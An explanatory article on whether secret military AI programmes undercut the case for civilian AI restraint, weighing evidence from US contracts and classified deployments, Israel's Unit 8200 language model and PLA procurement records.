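# Secret military AI development and the case for civilian restraint

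## What is the argument from secret military AI?

The argument from secret military AI is an objection to slowing or limiting civilian AI. Its proponents hold that armed forces and intelligence agencies will build the same systems in secret, whatever companies, researchers and lawmakers decide. On that view, a company that stops training a model, or a parliament that caps what companies may train, gives something up without making anyone safer.

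The objection matters in practice because industry leaders are now proposing a slowdown. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, published an essay asking the industry to slow down, and Sam Altman of OpenAI backed him. US President Donald Trump opposed the idea the next day, citing competition with China, according to Anews' *Trump opposes slowing down AI development amid competition with China* (2026). Such a slowdown is one form of civilian restraint, which means any decision by companies, researchers or lawmakers to slow, limit or refuse AI development or supply.

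### The premises

In speeches the argument often comes as a single sentence. Written out, it has four steps:

1. Armed forces or intelligence agencies develop powerful AI in secret.
2. They would go on doing so if civilians held back.
3. What they built would be at least as dangerous as what the civilians would have built.
4. So civilian restraint is useless, or does harm.

Any of the premises can be false while the others are true. An army's secret AI project might consist of a commercial model running on a locked-down network. The secret work is real, but if the company stops improving its model, the army's copy stops improving too, so the army does not carry on regardless. Another army might write, entirely on its own, software to pick out vehicles in drone footage. Whether that software is "at least as dangerous" depends on which danger is meant. It may well help to kill people, but it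 does not pose the danger that worries many advocates of a slowdown, which is that people lose control of AI more capable than they are.

The claim that militaries would continue developing AI if civilian work slowed down is also harder to prove than it looks, because it is hypothetical. Evidence that a secret programme is running today, such as a leaked budget line, does not establish what generals would do after a slowdown. They might lose suppliers they depend on, or they might equally hire the researchers whom companies had let go.

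### Futility and disadvantage

The conclusion that restraint is "useless, or does harm" combines two arguments. The futility argument is that restraint changes nothing, because someone else will build the system anyway. The disadvantage argument is that restraint does harm, because it lets a worse or hostile actor get ahead.

Suppose a company plans to train a model that can break into well-defended computer networks, and then cancels the plan. Anyone who calls the cancellation futile has to show that a secret laboratory, whoever runs it, would produce an equivalent model at about the same time, with safeguards no better than the company's. If the laboratory would need three more years, the cancellation delays such a model by three years. Anyone who calls the cancellation harmful has to show that the laboratory belongs to a hostile or less careful actor, that the company's decision changes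 who is ahead, and that the lead matters. Proof of a secret laboratory in the company's own country would therefore support the claim that the cancellation is futile but weaken the claim that it is harmful, since that country would still get the model.

People often claim both that restraint would change nothing and that it would do harm, but strictly these claims conflict. They can be combined by arguing that restraint might make no difference to whether the system is built but a large difference to who has it first. That is a disadvantage argument, and it needs evidence of the disadvantage.

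Both versions of the argument appeared in September 2026. In TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*, John Strand, the owner of Black Hills Information Security, said that the United States and China had enormous incentives to keep moving, and that calls for a slowdown therefore "don't have much bite". This is close to a pure futility argument, but Strand thought restrictions might work if both governments and the main AI laboratories negotiated together. He added that slowing down works only for someone who expects the other side to slow down too. Game theorists call this a trust dilemma, or stag hunt, in which each side prefers mutual restraint but will race if it expects the other to race.

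Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent stated the disadvantage argument plainly at a House Financial Services Committee hearing on 15 September. A member of Congress had said that it did not matter who first developed superintelligence (AI that far exceeds people at most cognitive tasks). Bessent objected that it matters a great deal whether good or bad people hold the technology, according to etnet's *【ＡＩ】貝森特強調美國須保持對華AI技術領先* (2026), a Chinese-language report drawing on Bloomberg.

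### Building a model, adapting one and using one

A secret programme needs different things from the civilian world depending on what it does with AI, and a few technical terms help distinguish the cases.

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Developers train such a model by running huge amounts of data through it and adjusting its weights, the internal numbers that determine its behaviour. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) this takes, and is a rough measure of the resources used to make a model. A secret programme to train a frontier model from scratch would have to obtain very large numbers of specialised chips, the electricity to run them and a staff of scarce experts, and hide all of this.

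Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on new data, and it costs far less than training a model from scratch. For example, Anysphere, the American company behind the coding tool Cursor, built its own coding model on top of Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot (Uren, 2026, *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*). Anyone can download an open-weight model's weights and change them. Running a finished model without changing its weights costs even less than fine-tuning.

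An army that trains its own frontier models could continue developing them after every civilian company had stopped, at least if it controlled its own chip supply. An army that uses or fine-tunes other people's models could keep its existing copy but would get no new ones. Open weights make the second army somewhat more independent, because a supplier can't withdraw a model that the army has already downloaded. They also make its use of AI harder to detect. Uren points out that when companies run open-weight models on their own machines, this use doesn't appear in the billing records of OpenRouter, a service that analysts use as a source of data on which models are popular. The same presumably applies to armies. Training a frontier model in secret is much harder than using a public one in secret, because training is a large industrial undertaking.

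A classified network is a government computer system cleared for secret or top-secret data. The US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, classifies these systems as Impact Levels 6 and 7. When a company installs its model on such a network, outsiders can no longer see what officers ask it to do. But the model may be the same one the company sells to everyone else, perhaps with some changes. News that a military has AI on a classified network is therefore good evidence that it uses AI secretly, but weak evidence that it has secretly built anything.

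### Existence, capability and use

Here, a secret programme means military or intelligence AI work whose existence, capability or use the government withholds from the public. People who argue about military AI easily confuse these three kinds of secrecy.

During the Second World War, the United States hid the existence of the Manhattan Project, which produced the first atomic bombs. A government can also announce a programme but keep quiet about how well its systems perform. Or it can publish its contract for a commercial model, whose abilities anyone can test, but refuse to discuss the operations in which its officers use the model.

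Government papers on AI are partly secret in the same way. In November 2025, a US congressional commission on China put one of its priority recommendations, on competition in AI and other advanced technologies, in a classified annex, as The Tribune's *US-China Commission flags 10 urgent recommendations for US Congress* reported. The public knows what the recommendation is about but has not seen its content.

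The claim that a military is ahead of the public frontier is about hidden capability. A leaked story about a chatbot in a military operation establishes hidden use, but not that the military has a better chatbot than its citizens do. Claims of hidden existence are the hardest to argue about, because a perfectly kept secret leaves the same public record as a programme that nobody started.

### Who makes the argument, and in what words

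The best-known official text in this debate comes from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress set up in 2000 to follow the security effects of trade with China. Its *2024 Report to Congress*, which all 12 commissioners approved, identifies ten of its 32 recommendations as the most important. The first is that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence (AGI).

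AGI commonly means AI that matches people at most cognitive tasks, but the commissioners used it to mean AI that would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. That definition goes some way towards superintelligence, which *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) treats as a separate and later stage. To reach AGI, the Commission particularly wanted Congress to give the government authority and money for multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. It also wanted Congress to direct the secretary of defense to give AI supplies a "DX rating", the top priority label for US defence orders, which moves an order to the front of a supplier's queue.

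The Washington Times (2024) noted that the Commission's model, the Manhattan Project, was a secret crash programme. But the Commission's proposal was public, and it asked Congress to create a programme rather than reporting that one existed. Under the proposal, private companies would receive contracts to help build AGI. Such a programme would depend heavily on civilian firms, so their refusal to take part would be a serious problem.

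The Commission's public evidence about China was also more modest than the remedy it proposed. In its findings on AI, the Commission described Chinese work on "cognitive warfare" and on military applications such as unmanned vehicles, data processing and decision-making. It put the United States ahead in advanced chips, total computing power and models. The findings included no report of a secret Chinese AGI programme. The commissioners received classified briefings that year and are allowed to put what they learn in a classified annex. They may therefore have known more than they published, but readers without a clearance cannot check.

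Trump's statements of September 2026 are shorter and cruder. On 13 September, a reporter at his golf resort in Ireland asked him whether the AI industry should slow down or face regulation. Trump replied that the United States was leading China and that he wanted to keep it that way, because "whoever wins AI wins". He accepted that the government could put up guardrails, but named none, and said that unidentified "negative forces" were raising dangers that would not materialise. ChinaTechNews' *US Must Beat China In AI Race, Regulation Can Wait* (2026) reports that he also thought winning would help to address the risks, which would make speed a safety measure. On 26 September, after a summit with the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, Trump said that the United States was not going to be "putting on brakes". According to ChinaTechNews' *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026), he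 also opposed combining American and Chinese work on AI, arguing that a country in the lead does not open up its technology to the other side.

Bessent had gone further on 8 September. "There is no day after tomorrow if China wins at this," he told an audience in Washington, suggesting that the large US defence budget would then fail to protect the country. *US’ Bessent warns ‘nothing would matter’ if China wins the AI race*, a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, interpreted the remark as aimed at Americans who object to data centres near their homes. Bessent did not rule out all contact with China. Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Scoop*, reported a week later that the United States was open to discussing "shared risks" from AI with China.

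These are all disadvantage arguments. Trump and Bessent fear a slowdown because they think the United States would lose its lead. Since they expect such a large effect, their statements don't support the claim that American restraint would change nothing.

Other members of the administration had already warned against moving slowly on AI. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) quotes Vice President JD Vance's warning that an American pause could leave everyone "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." It also quotes Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth, who ordered the use of AI in a range of military systems because "speed wins" and because he thought moving slowly was riskier than imperfect alignment (AI that does not fully do what people intend). Of the two, only Hegseth was talking about armed forces, and he was speaking publicly about his own country's.

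### From "China" to a secret programme

In these September remarks, Trump and Bessent named China, but neither pointed to a secret military programme. "China" can refer to the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's military, or to the government in general, or to companies such as DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba. Bloomberg linked Bessent's speech to American worries about Chinese open-weight models that are nearly as good as American ones and much cheaper. The weights of these models are public, not secret. China could even gain ground without leading in models. USCC's *Two Loops* (2026) describes how open models might strengthen Chinese industry by spreading AI through its factories, with less need for the most advanced hardware.

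So a speaker who cites China as evidence of secret military programmes has to show that China's military or intelligence services, and not only Chinese companies, are developing AI; that they are seeking general-purpose systems near the frontier; that they hide this work; and that they could continue it without civilian suppliers at home or abroad. Some specialists doubt that China is seeking such systems. Chan (2026), a fellow at the Brookings Institution, told Congress that AGI is not the goal of Chinese policymakers.

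The Commission's 2026 report describes the PLA as seeking Nvidia's most advanced chips for military AI, according to UA.News' *US Commission Says China Seeks Nvidia Chips for Military AI*. Arab48's *تقرير أميركي* (2026) adds that the chips are for "intelligent warfare", with AI in weapons, command systems, targeting and logistics. Because the report is public and names an army, it is better evidence than a politician's remark about "China". However, it covers the purchase of chips and their use in weapons and command, not a secret attempt at AGI. Defenders of the argument can cite it to show that the army is determined enough to get round American export controls, while critics can reply that the army still needs an American company's product.

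A joint statement by three US security agencies on 8 September raises the same difficulty. The agencies said that Chinese AI companies had extracted billions of tokens, the small units of text that models process, from leading American models, possibly with the Chinese government's knowledge. Arbel and Tokson conclude from such copying, as the critic does, that the faster the United States advances, the sooner China follows. If they are right, slower progress at the American frontier would also slow China.

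Defenders can reasonably reply that the distinction between companies and armies hardly matters if the state can take whatever a company makes. The 2024 Commission wrote of "ostensibly private" Chinese efforts to develop advanced models. This reply supports the disadvantage argument more than the claim about secret development, because an army that takes over a company's published model doesn't need a secret laboratory, and its progress depends on how fast the company moves.

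The argument therefore depends on a series of factual questions:

1. What AI work do US armed forces and intelligence agencies carry out in secret, and who built the models they use?
2. What do China, Israel and other states do in secret, and what are they trying to build?
3. Could any secret programme have a system ahead of the best public ones?
4. Do civilian laws and pauses reach military work, or stop short of it?
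5. When companies refused military work, did the work stop, slow down or go to another supplier?
6. When people feared a rival's secret weapons programme in the past, did the programme turn out to exist?
7. How much of what one actor declines to do do others do instead? This is the question of replaceability, and the moral force of "someone else will build it" depends on it.
8. Does secrecy make rivals race harder, or hold back?
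9. Could outsiders detect a hidden AI programme, so that states could check whether the other side was keeping to an agreement?

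## What is known about secret AI work in the United States?

Contracts and official announcements confirm that US armed forces and intelligence agencies run commercial AI models on classified networks. The Pentagon has also discussed training those models further on secret data, though the main evidence for this is one unnamed official. Nobody has published evidence that a US agency has trained a frontier model from scratch. The difference matters because an agency that runs a company's model depends on that company for the next one.

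### Commercial models on classified networks

At the start of 2026 the Pentagon had little choice of supplier for its classified networks. Anthropic was the only AI company whose models were available there, and only through third parties, according to a February report by Reuters in iTnews' *Pentagon pushing AI companies to expand on classified networks*. Most of the tools that other companies had built for the military ran on unclassified networks used for administration. (Intelligence agencies may have had more choice. Microsoft told Bloomberg in May 2024 that it had installed OpenAI's GPT-4 for them on a top-secret cloud with no internet connection.)

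The Pentagon then quickly widened its choice of AI suppliers, partly because it had fallen out with Anthropic over limits on military use. OpenAI reached a deal in late February and confirmed in *Our agreement with the Department of War* that it covered "deploying advanced AI systems in classified environments". On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies: SpaceX (which now includes Elon Musk's AI company xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies* reports that the agreements cover Impact Level 6 and Impact Level 7, for "lawful operational use".

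An announced agreement doesn't mean a model is already running. A Pentagon official said some of the companies had active contracts while others had yet to sign formal ones, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Google, Nvidia and other tech titans sign AI deal with the Pentagon* (2026). Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) noted that the Pentagon did not say when the models would be available or how much, if anything, it was paying. Amazon and Microsoft had worked in classified environments for years, and it was unclear whether the new agreements changed much for them, according to the San Mateo Daily Journal's *US military reaches deals with 7 tech companies to use their AI*.

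Not all eight companies supply frontier models. A source familiar with Nvidia's deal told the Los Angeles Times that the deal covered Nemotron, a family of models for building AI agents, and not Nvidia's chips. Reflection had not publicly released any model by July, according to Warren (2026), a letter from Senator Elizabeth Warren to Pete Hegseth. Reflection could be supplying the military with something the public has not seen, or it could have signed early. Warren asked Hegseth why his department had chosen the company.

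Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon policy adviser now at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told DefenseScoop that the May agreements were "long overdue". She said they gave officials the same capabilities that civilians have in everyday life. If she is right, the general-purpose AI on classified networks had lagged behind what the public could use, at least for office work.

Much less is publicly known about how officers use the models. The Wall Street Journal reported in March that US Central Command had used Anthropic's models in the bombing of Iran, including to identify targets. When Bloomberg asked Dario Amodei whether the military had used his company's tools in a strike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren, he said he didn't know. The military's use of a model can therefore be secret even from the company that supplies it. Warren complained that Congress had no meaningful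 details either, and asked Hegseth ten questions about contract terms, target selection, surveillance and testing.

### The July 2025 contracts

The most detailed documents come from a lawsuit. The Intercept, an American investigative news site, sued under the Freedom of Information Act and obtained more than 400 pages about the Pentagon's contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, including what the money was for. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office publicly announced all four contracts in July 2025, each with a ceiling of $200 million (CDAO, 2025).

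According to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026), the companies agreed to build prototypes of AI tools for uses ranging from logistics and military intelligence to automated decision-making and "warfighting". These prototypes became the basis of the tools now on classified networks. The companies also agreed to brief the Pentagon on how their best models performed and where the technology was heading, and Google agreed to brief it on how adversaries use AI. In return, the Pentagon could brief the companies on missions, threats and its plans for AI, and give them test data for military tasks.

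One passage is some evidence that the Pentagon does not already have more advanced AI than the frontier companies. The drafters wrote that these companies have a "clear vision of the next wave" of AI developments and can help the Pentagon "avoid strategic surprise". Officials with access to a more advanced model would have less reason to pay companies for forecasts. The passage is only suggestive, because the officials who write commercial contracts may not know about every secret programme in the government.

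OpenAI's amended contract of 27 February 2026 provides for company engineers to work inside the military, including in combatant commands, which direct US operations in a region or field. So the Pentagon was buying both the model and the staff to install and use it. Sophia Goodfriend, who researches military AI at the University of Cambridge, told The Intercept that the companies were "far more closely integrated" into the Pentagon's AI development than people had understood. Her account suggests that the civilian companies are part of the military programme, which makes it harder to argue that the programme would carry on without them.

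The government blacked out a good deal of the released papers. Later versions of the contracts list additional deliverables, but officials removed the descriptions, citing military secrecy and corporate confidentiality. These items could be anything from training courses to a specially trained model. Officials also removed an entire section titled "System Oversight" from OpenAI's February amendment. The papers include only one contract for deployment on classified networks, OpenAI's, and The Intercept is still waiting for the other companies' equivalents.

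### The request for "minimal refusal rates"

Commercial models decline some requests, such as those for help building a weapon. Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, reports that an updated OpenAI contract, labelled "P00003", contains a clause that calls for "minimal refusal rates", which suggests that the Pentagon wanted a model that would decline as few requests as possible. A separate document, which both sides signed on 6 February, indicates that OpenAI agreed that day to P00003, an expanded version of the contract.

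OpenAI denies accepting the clause. A spokesperson said the released document was an earlier draft, and that OpenAI had rejected the language and the Pentagon had removed it. The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and none of the papers it received was marked as a draft. A Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon first confirmed that the document was the signed version. Hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer withdrew the confirmation and said the Pentagon needed more time to look into it.

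Both accounts agree that the Pentagon proposed the clause. It is unknown whether OpenAI ever delivered such a model. A model with fewer refusals would be more dangerous in some hands than the public version, but it would not amount to a secret lead in capability, because its underlying abilities would come from the same training.

### Training on classified data

An officer can already give a secret document to a model on a classified network and ask questions about it. The model uses the document to answer, but its weights don't change. Training on secret documents would change the weights, so the model would retain some of what it learned in every later conversation.

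In March 2026 MIT Technology Review, citing a single unnamed US defence official, reported that the Pentagon was discussing plans to let AI companies train models on classified data. The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data* summarises the procedure. An accredited data centre would hold a copy of a company's model together with the classified data. The Pentagon would keep ownership of the data, and company staff would see it only in rare cases and with a security clearance. Before using any classified data, officials would test how well models performed after training on unclassified data such as commercial satellite images. Earlier contracts had allowed training only of older image-recognition models, and only on commercially available data.

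The main security problem with training AI models on classified data is that a model could reveal that data to users who lack clearance for it. OODA Loop's *The Pentagon is planning for AI companies to train on classified data*, which reproduces the opening of the original report, mentions "unique security risks" from putting surveillance reports and similar intelligence into a model.

It isn't clear whether the training has begun. In September, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent 2026) reported that US officials had described early deployments of "military-tuned" frontier models. The phrase may refer to fine-tuning, but people also call a model "tuned" after only changing its instructions or connecting it to new data. The July 2025 contracts mention "iterative refinement of frontier AI models" for intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and autonomous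 systems, which is just as ambiguous.

If the training goes ahead, it could give the military a secret advantage on some tasks. A model trained on decades of classified satellite images might well interpret such images better than any public model. But it would start from a company's model, and its general abilities would come mostly from the original training.

### Maven, Sentient and other government systems

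The US government also has AI programmes that are older than the chatbots. Project Maven began in 2017 to develop software that identifies objects in drone footage. Its successor, the Maven Smart System, combines intelligence from many sources and helps commanders follow a battle and direct forces. The Pentagon treats it as its flagship AI platform, but the data-analysis company Palantir built it. Anthropic's Claude reached classified networks as part of Palantir's Maven toolkit. Pentagon leaders have ordered that Maven become a "program of record", a status that gives a military project a lasting place in the budget.

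A better example of secret government work is Sentient, a system of the National Reconnaissance Office, which builds and operates US spy satellites. The agency has released heavily redacted papers describing work on Sentient going back to about 2010. The system takes in large amounts of data, finds patterns and helps decide where satellites should look next. The public knows roughly what it does but little about how well it works.

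Sentient shows that an American agency can develop AI for years with little public knowledge, and defenders of the argument from secret military AI can fairly cite it for that. But it does not show that a secret frontier model exists. Its published purpose is narrow, and it began before the large language models that are the main current concern.

In 2023 a Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) official told Bloomberg that the agency was preparing a ChatGPT-style chatbot to help analysts search public information. The official did not identify the underlying model. An agency that announces its "own" chatbot may have built only the search software and the interface, and used someone else's model.

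US Cyber Command, which conducts military operations in computer networks, has been unusually open about its approach. Its chief AI officer, Brigadier General Reid Novotny, told Axios that the command was building infrastructure to let its operators switch between models from any source, even "an open-source made-in-China model". Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026) reports that 2026 is the first year the command has had dedicated money for AI, and that it is spending the money on this infrastructure and on trials of commercial models. Novotny also spoke hypothetically of training a model "to go hack an entire country". The command may therefore hope to train custom models, but overall he described it as wanting the best available models and not expecting to build them itself.

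### The Super Intelligence Office

The Pentagon renamed its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office the Super Intelligence Office on 13 November 2026, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office* (2026). Its head, Cameron Stanley, said that the office would "harness the full power of sovereign Super Intelligence". The name and the statement could mislead people into thinking that the government has built a superintelligent system or is about to.

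The new name follows a September executive order in which Trump told federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". Under Marine Corps guidance, the term covers the same technologies as the legal definition of AI. The Pentagon promised in a release, reprinted in Soldier Systems' *Archive for the ‘AI / ML’ Category* (2026), that existing programmes would continue "uninterrupted under the new banner". Trump also formed a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office* lists the heads of the Federal Trade Commission and the federal personnel office among its members, so it looks more like a policy committee than a laboratory.

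The redesign that came with the new name did reduce what outsiders can see. Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, found that the office's website now names only Stanley and his deputy, where earlier versions had listed other officials. An anonymous source said the director of the Maven Smart System had left that post, and Pentagon spokespeople would not confirm who was running the programme. A missing staff list is weak evidence of a new secret project, though it makes such a project harder to notice.

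### Access to unreleased models

In the spring of 2026 at least one intelligence agency, the National Security Agency (NSA), had access to a model that the public could not use. The NSA intercepts foreign communications and protects government systems. Anthropic was withholding the model, Mythos Preview, because of its hacking abilities. Axios reported the NSA's access as fact, while Breaking Defense qualified it with "reportedly". Neither described what the NSA did with the model. The agency that helps to protect civilian networks did not have access.

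So an agency that secretly uses a model before its release can be ahead of the public for a time without having built anything. The futility argument is therefore stronger against limits on release than against limits on training. If companies stopped releasing models to the public but kept training them, agencies with early access could keep advancing, and their lead over everyone else would grow. They could not advance this way if companies stopped training stronger models.

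### Budgets and inventories

Spending figures are a limited guide to military AI work. For fiscal year 2026 the Pentagon requested $13.4 billion for autonomy and autonomous systems, but about $9.4 billion of this was for uncrewed aircraft. The total includes drones that fly themselves but may leave out a chatbot bought as part of an ordinary software contract.

Individual contracts are more informative. In July 2026 the Pentagon placed an $821 million order with Accenture Federal Services for work on the War Data Platform, including data operations, cybersecurity and user support, according to ExecutiveGov. That is slightly more than the combined ceilings of the four July 2025 contracts with AI companies, and actual payments under those contracts can be much smaller than the ceilings. Poulson, in *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed*, describes a $3.5 million contract as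 OpenAI's largest public payout from the federal government. Seeing the disclosure required a login, and Poulson also found artificial entries in the public procurement database, so even unclassified spending is hard to track.

The United States' secret budget is large enough to pay for a secret AI programme. In fiscal year 2024 the country spent $76.5 billion on its national intelligence programme and $29.8 billion on its military intelligence programme. The government publishes these totals but not how much of them it spends on AI. It also has other classified military spending. The size of the budget is not evidence that a secret AI programme exists, since the same money pays for satellites, analysts and spies.

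The Pentagon has had trouble listing its own AI projects. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in March 2022 that the department's first AI inventory left out classified activities. Nobody can therefore use that inventory to rule out a secret programme. Officials told the GAO that later phases would address such limitations, but the GAO found that they had no full plan for doing so. The Pentagon may have improved its inventory in the more than four years since then.

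### What the missing evidence is worth

The lack of evidence for a secret frontier model means more if such a project would be likely to leave public traces. Suppose, for illustration, that someone initially believes there is a 10% chance that a US agency has trained one. If such a project would leave a public trace half the time, finding no trace should lower the estimate to about 5%. If it would leave a trace only one time in ten, the estimate should fall only to about 9%. Finding no trace is therefore weak evidence that no such model exists, unless a training run of that size would be very hard to hide, which depends on the chips, electricity and staff it would need.

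Officials' behavior is better evidence than silence. When the Pentagon decided to remove Anthropic's models from its classified networks, it turned to other companies. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, called it "irresponsible to be reliant on any one partner" and listed open-source models, proprietary models and commercial cloud services as the alternatives. The NSA used Anthropic's unreleased model while the administration was trying to ban the company from government work. These choices are easier to explain if the government has no equivalent model of its own.

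The commercial contracts don't settle whether a secret project exists. Secret programmes often restrict knowledge to a small group, so Michael's staff might sign contracts without knowing about work elsewhere. An agency with a powerful model might also keep it for a few important missions and buy ordinary chatbots for everyone else. And a project that began recently might not have produced anything useful yet.

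## What is known about secret AI work in China, Israel and other states?

The clearest documented case of a military secretly training its own language model comes from Israel. The evidence on China is broader but less direct, and consists mostly of public purchasing notices in which units of the PLA, China's military, often ask for tools built on commercial models. The evidence on both countries includes no frontier model trained in secret.

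### Unit 8200's language model

In March 2025 the Guardian, +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call jointly revealed that Unit 8200, the Israeli army's surveillance and cyber warfare unit, was training a ChatGPT-like model on Palestinians' intercepted phone calls and text messages. The Guardian published the findings in Davies and Abraham's *Israeli military creating ChatGPT-like tool using vast collection of Palestinian surveillance data* (2025), and +972, an Israeli-Palestinian magazine, ran its own version, *Israel developing ChatGPT-like tool that weaponizes surveillance of Palestinians*.

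Three Israeli security sources with knowledge of the project confirmed to the reporters that the model existed. An intelligence officer, Chaked Roger Joseph Sayedoff, had already discussed it publicly in a 2024 lecture at a conference in Tel Aviv, though few people noticed. He presented himself as the project's lead and described an attempt to collect "all the data the State of Israel has ever had in Arabic".

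According to +972 Magazine, the Israeli army set up a team to explore generative AI when ChatGPT came out in November 2022, but the team made little progress at first. OpenAI refused to give Unit 8200 direct access to its model or let the unit install it on an internal, offline system. The models available then also handled only standard Arabic, which is used in newspapers and formal letters, not spoken dialects. Spoken Arabic is rarely written online, so developers relying on public text have little to train on.

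The intercepted conversations filled that gap. One source put the training data at 100 billion words of Arabic, which the army had obtained partly through surveillance. Even calls with no intelligence value were useful for teaching a model how people talk. A source gave the example of someone phoning a friend to say he was waiting outside the school. The Jerusalem Post, summarising the investigation, reports that the unit also used Lebanese dialects.

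The turning point came when Israel called up reservists for the Gaza war after 7 October 2023. Unit 8200 then sought out Israelis who knew how to build language models and worked at companies such as Google, Meta and Microsoft. A security source said that only a very exclusive group of companies had previously had this knowledge. Ori Goshen, co-chief executive of the Israeli language-model company AI21 Labs, confirmed that some of his employees had worked on the project during reserve duty. Google said that its employees' reserve duty "is not connected to Google", while Meta and Microsoft declined to comment.

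The unit was still training the model in the second half of 2024. The reporters could not establish whether the unit had since started using the model, or exactly how it planned to use it. They did not give the model's size, and it is unclear whether the unit trained it from scratch or started from an existing open-weight model. The army's spokesperson would not answer specific questions.

If the figure of 100 billion words is right, it does not suggest a frontier model. OpenAI trained GPT-3, released in 2020, on about 300 billion tokens. An Arabic word usually takes more than one token, so the two amounts of text are roughly comparable, although the unit may also have used other text.

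Unit 8200 is probably the best example available to defenders of the argument from secret military AI. After OpenAI refused to supply it, the unit trained its own model, but it made little progress until the war brought in specialists from the civilian industry. The army also eventually bought access to OpenAI's technology through Microsoft's Azure cloud service.

Armies can do serious harm with AI that is far from the frontier, and a pause in training frontier models would not stop programs that use it. Unit 8200 already uses smaller language models to transcribe and translate calls and, according to two sources, to pick out Palestinians who express anger at the occupation. Intelligence sources told +972 Magazine that these tools, together with mass surveillance, had significantly increased the number of arrests in the West Bank. Earlier investigations by the magazine and Local Call described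 Lavender, a program the army used to produce a "kill list" of tens of thousands of Palestinians despite knowing that about 10% of its results were wrong.

### How researchers study Chinese military AI

Most public knowledge about the PLA's use of AI comes from documents that the PLA has put online. Units post purchasing notices so that companies can bid for the work. The main studies of these notices come from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Its researchers use requests for proposal, which describe what a unit wants to buy, and award notices, which name the winner and often the price.

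McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, collected 2,857 AI-related award notices from 2023 and 2024. They found the relevant notices with keyword searches and a language model, and checked some of the model's results by hand. The notices named 1,560 winning organisations, 338 of which had won at least two contracts.

Nearly three-quarters of those 338 were companies that reported no state ownership, and two-thirds of these companies were founded after 2010. Long-established state-owned companies and defence-linked research institutes still took eleven of the top fifteen places. The researchers warn that many of the apparently private companies almost certainly have indirect or hidden ties to the state.

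Most of the contracts were small. The 2,090 notices that listed prices totaled $535.5 million, an average of about $256,000 per contract. Sums of that size can pay for software, servers and prototypes, but not for training a frontier model.

A second study, *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), examined more than 9,000 PLA requests from the same two years. PLA units wanted AI to detect American ships and submarines, predict social unrest, make deepfakes, recognise people by their gait and help officers choose targets. One unit wanted to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Another asked for a system to combine several "large foundation models" to process video, speech, text and code from news and government sources.

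Most of the requests had small budgets, and many set deadlines of only three to six months, which the researchers interpret as a sign of experimentation. None was for a major weapons system. The requests show only what units wanted, and Probasco and colleagues could not tell whether the winning proposals led to working systems or how well those systems performed. Other researchers would struggle to check their interpretation because the requests are no longer online and the authors withheld the references as too sensitive.

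Neither study includes classified documents, which affects the mix of projects they find as well as the totals. The PLA publishes requests partly to attract companies that have never worked for it, so any sample of them will lean towards commercial technology. Companies that do well can later win contracts by private invitation, which outsiders don't see. A military institute training a frontier model would have little reason to advertise it on a bidding website. The notices are therefore good evidence that the PLA wants commercial AI, but poor evidence that it has no other kind.

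Articles by Chinese officers and engineers give some idea of what the military's experts think. Georgetown's CSET reviewed 59 Chinese-language journal articles from 2020 to 2022 and found that many of the writers feared the PLA was behind the US military in developing and fielding AI. The review is now mainly of historical interest because ChatGPT appeared only at the end of that period. Experts who want a larger budget also have a motive to describe their own side as behind. Patent applications are another source, but they do not show that anyone uses the inventions they describe.

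### DeepSeek, Qwen and Llama in military hands

PLA units have asked for Chinese models by name. McFaul and Bresnick describe several such requests from 2025 in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*. In March, a unit in Anhui province wanted a cyber range, a simulated network for practising attack and defence, that would work with DeepSeek and offer "intelligent attack". In August, another unit wanted a DeepSeek model for translation, drafting documents and analysing flight paths. Another request was for a DeepSeek-based system to command groups of unmanned vehicles.

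The Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* counted dozens of procurement documents naming DeepSeek over six months of 2025, a small number for a platform that posts around 25,000 notices a day. Private companies won most of the contracts to build the DeepSeek tools. One of the largest winners, 100 Trust, sells computing equipment based mainly on chips from the Chinese company Huawei. Using this equipment would make the PLA less dependent on American suppliers.

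In November 2026 two committees of the US House of Representatives published a report on the PLA's use of Chinese models in cyber training. According to *China's Military Uses AI for Cyber Drills, US Report Raises Concerns* (2026), the models included DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen. The PLA had also explored running them, along with models from Moonshot and MiniMax, on isolated internal networks, much as US agencies run commercial models on classified networks. The committees cited procurement records in which the military sought servers to run the models for a command system. These records are stronger evidence that the military intended to use the models than that it actually used them.

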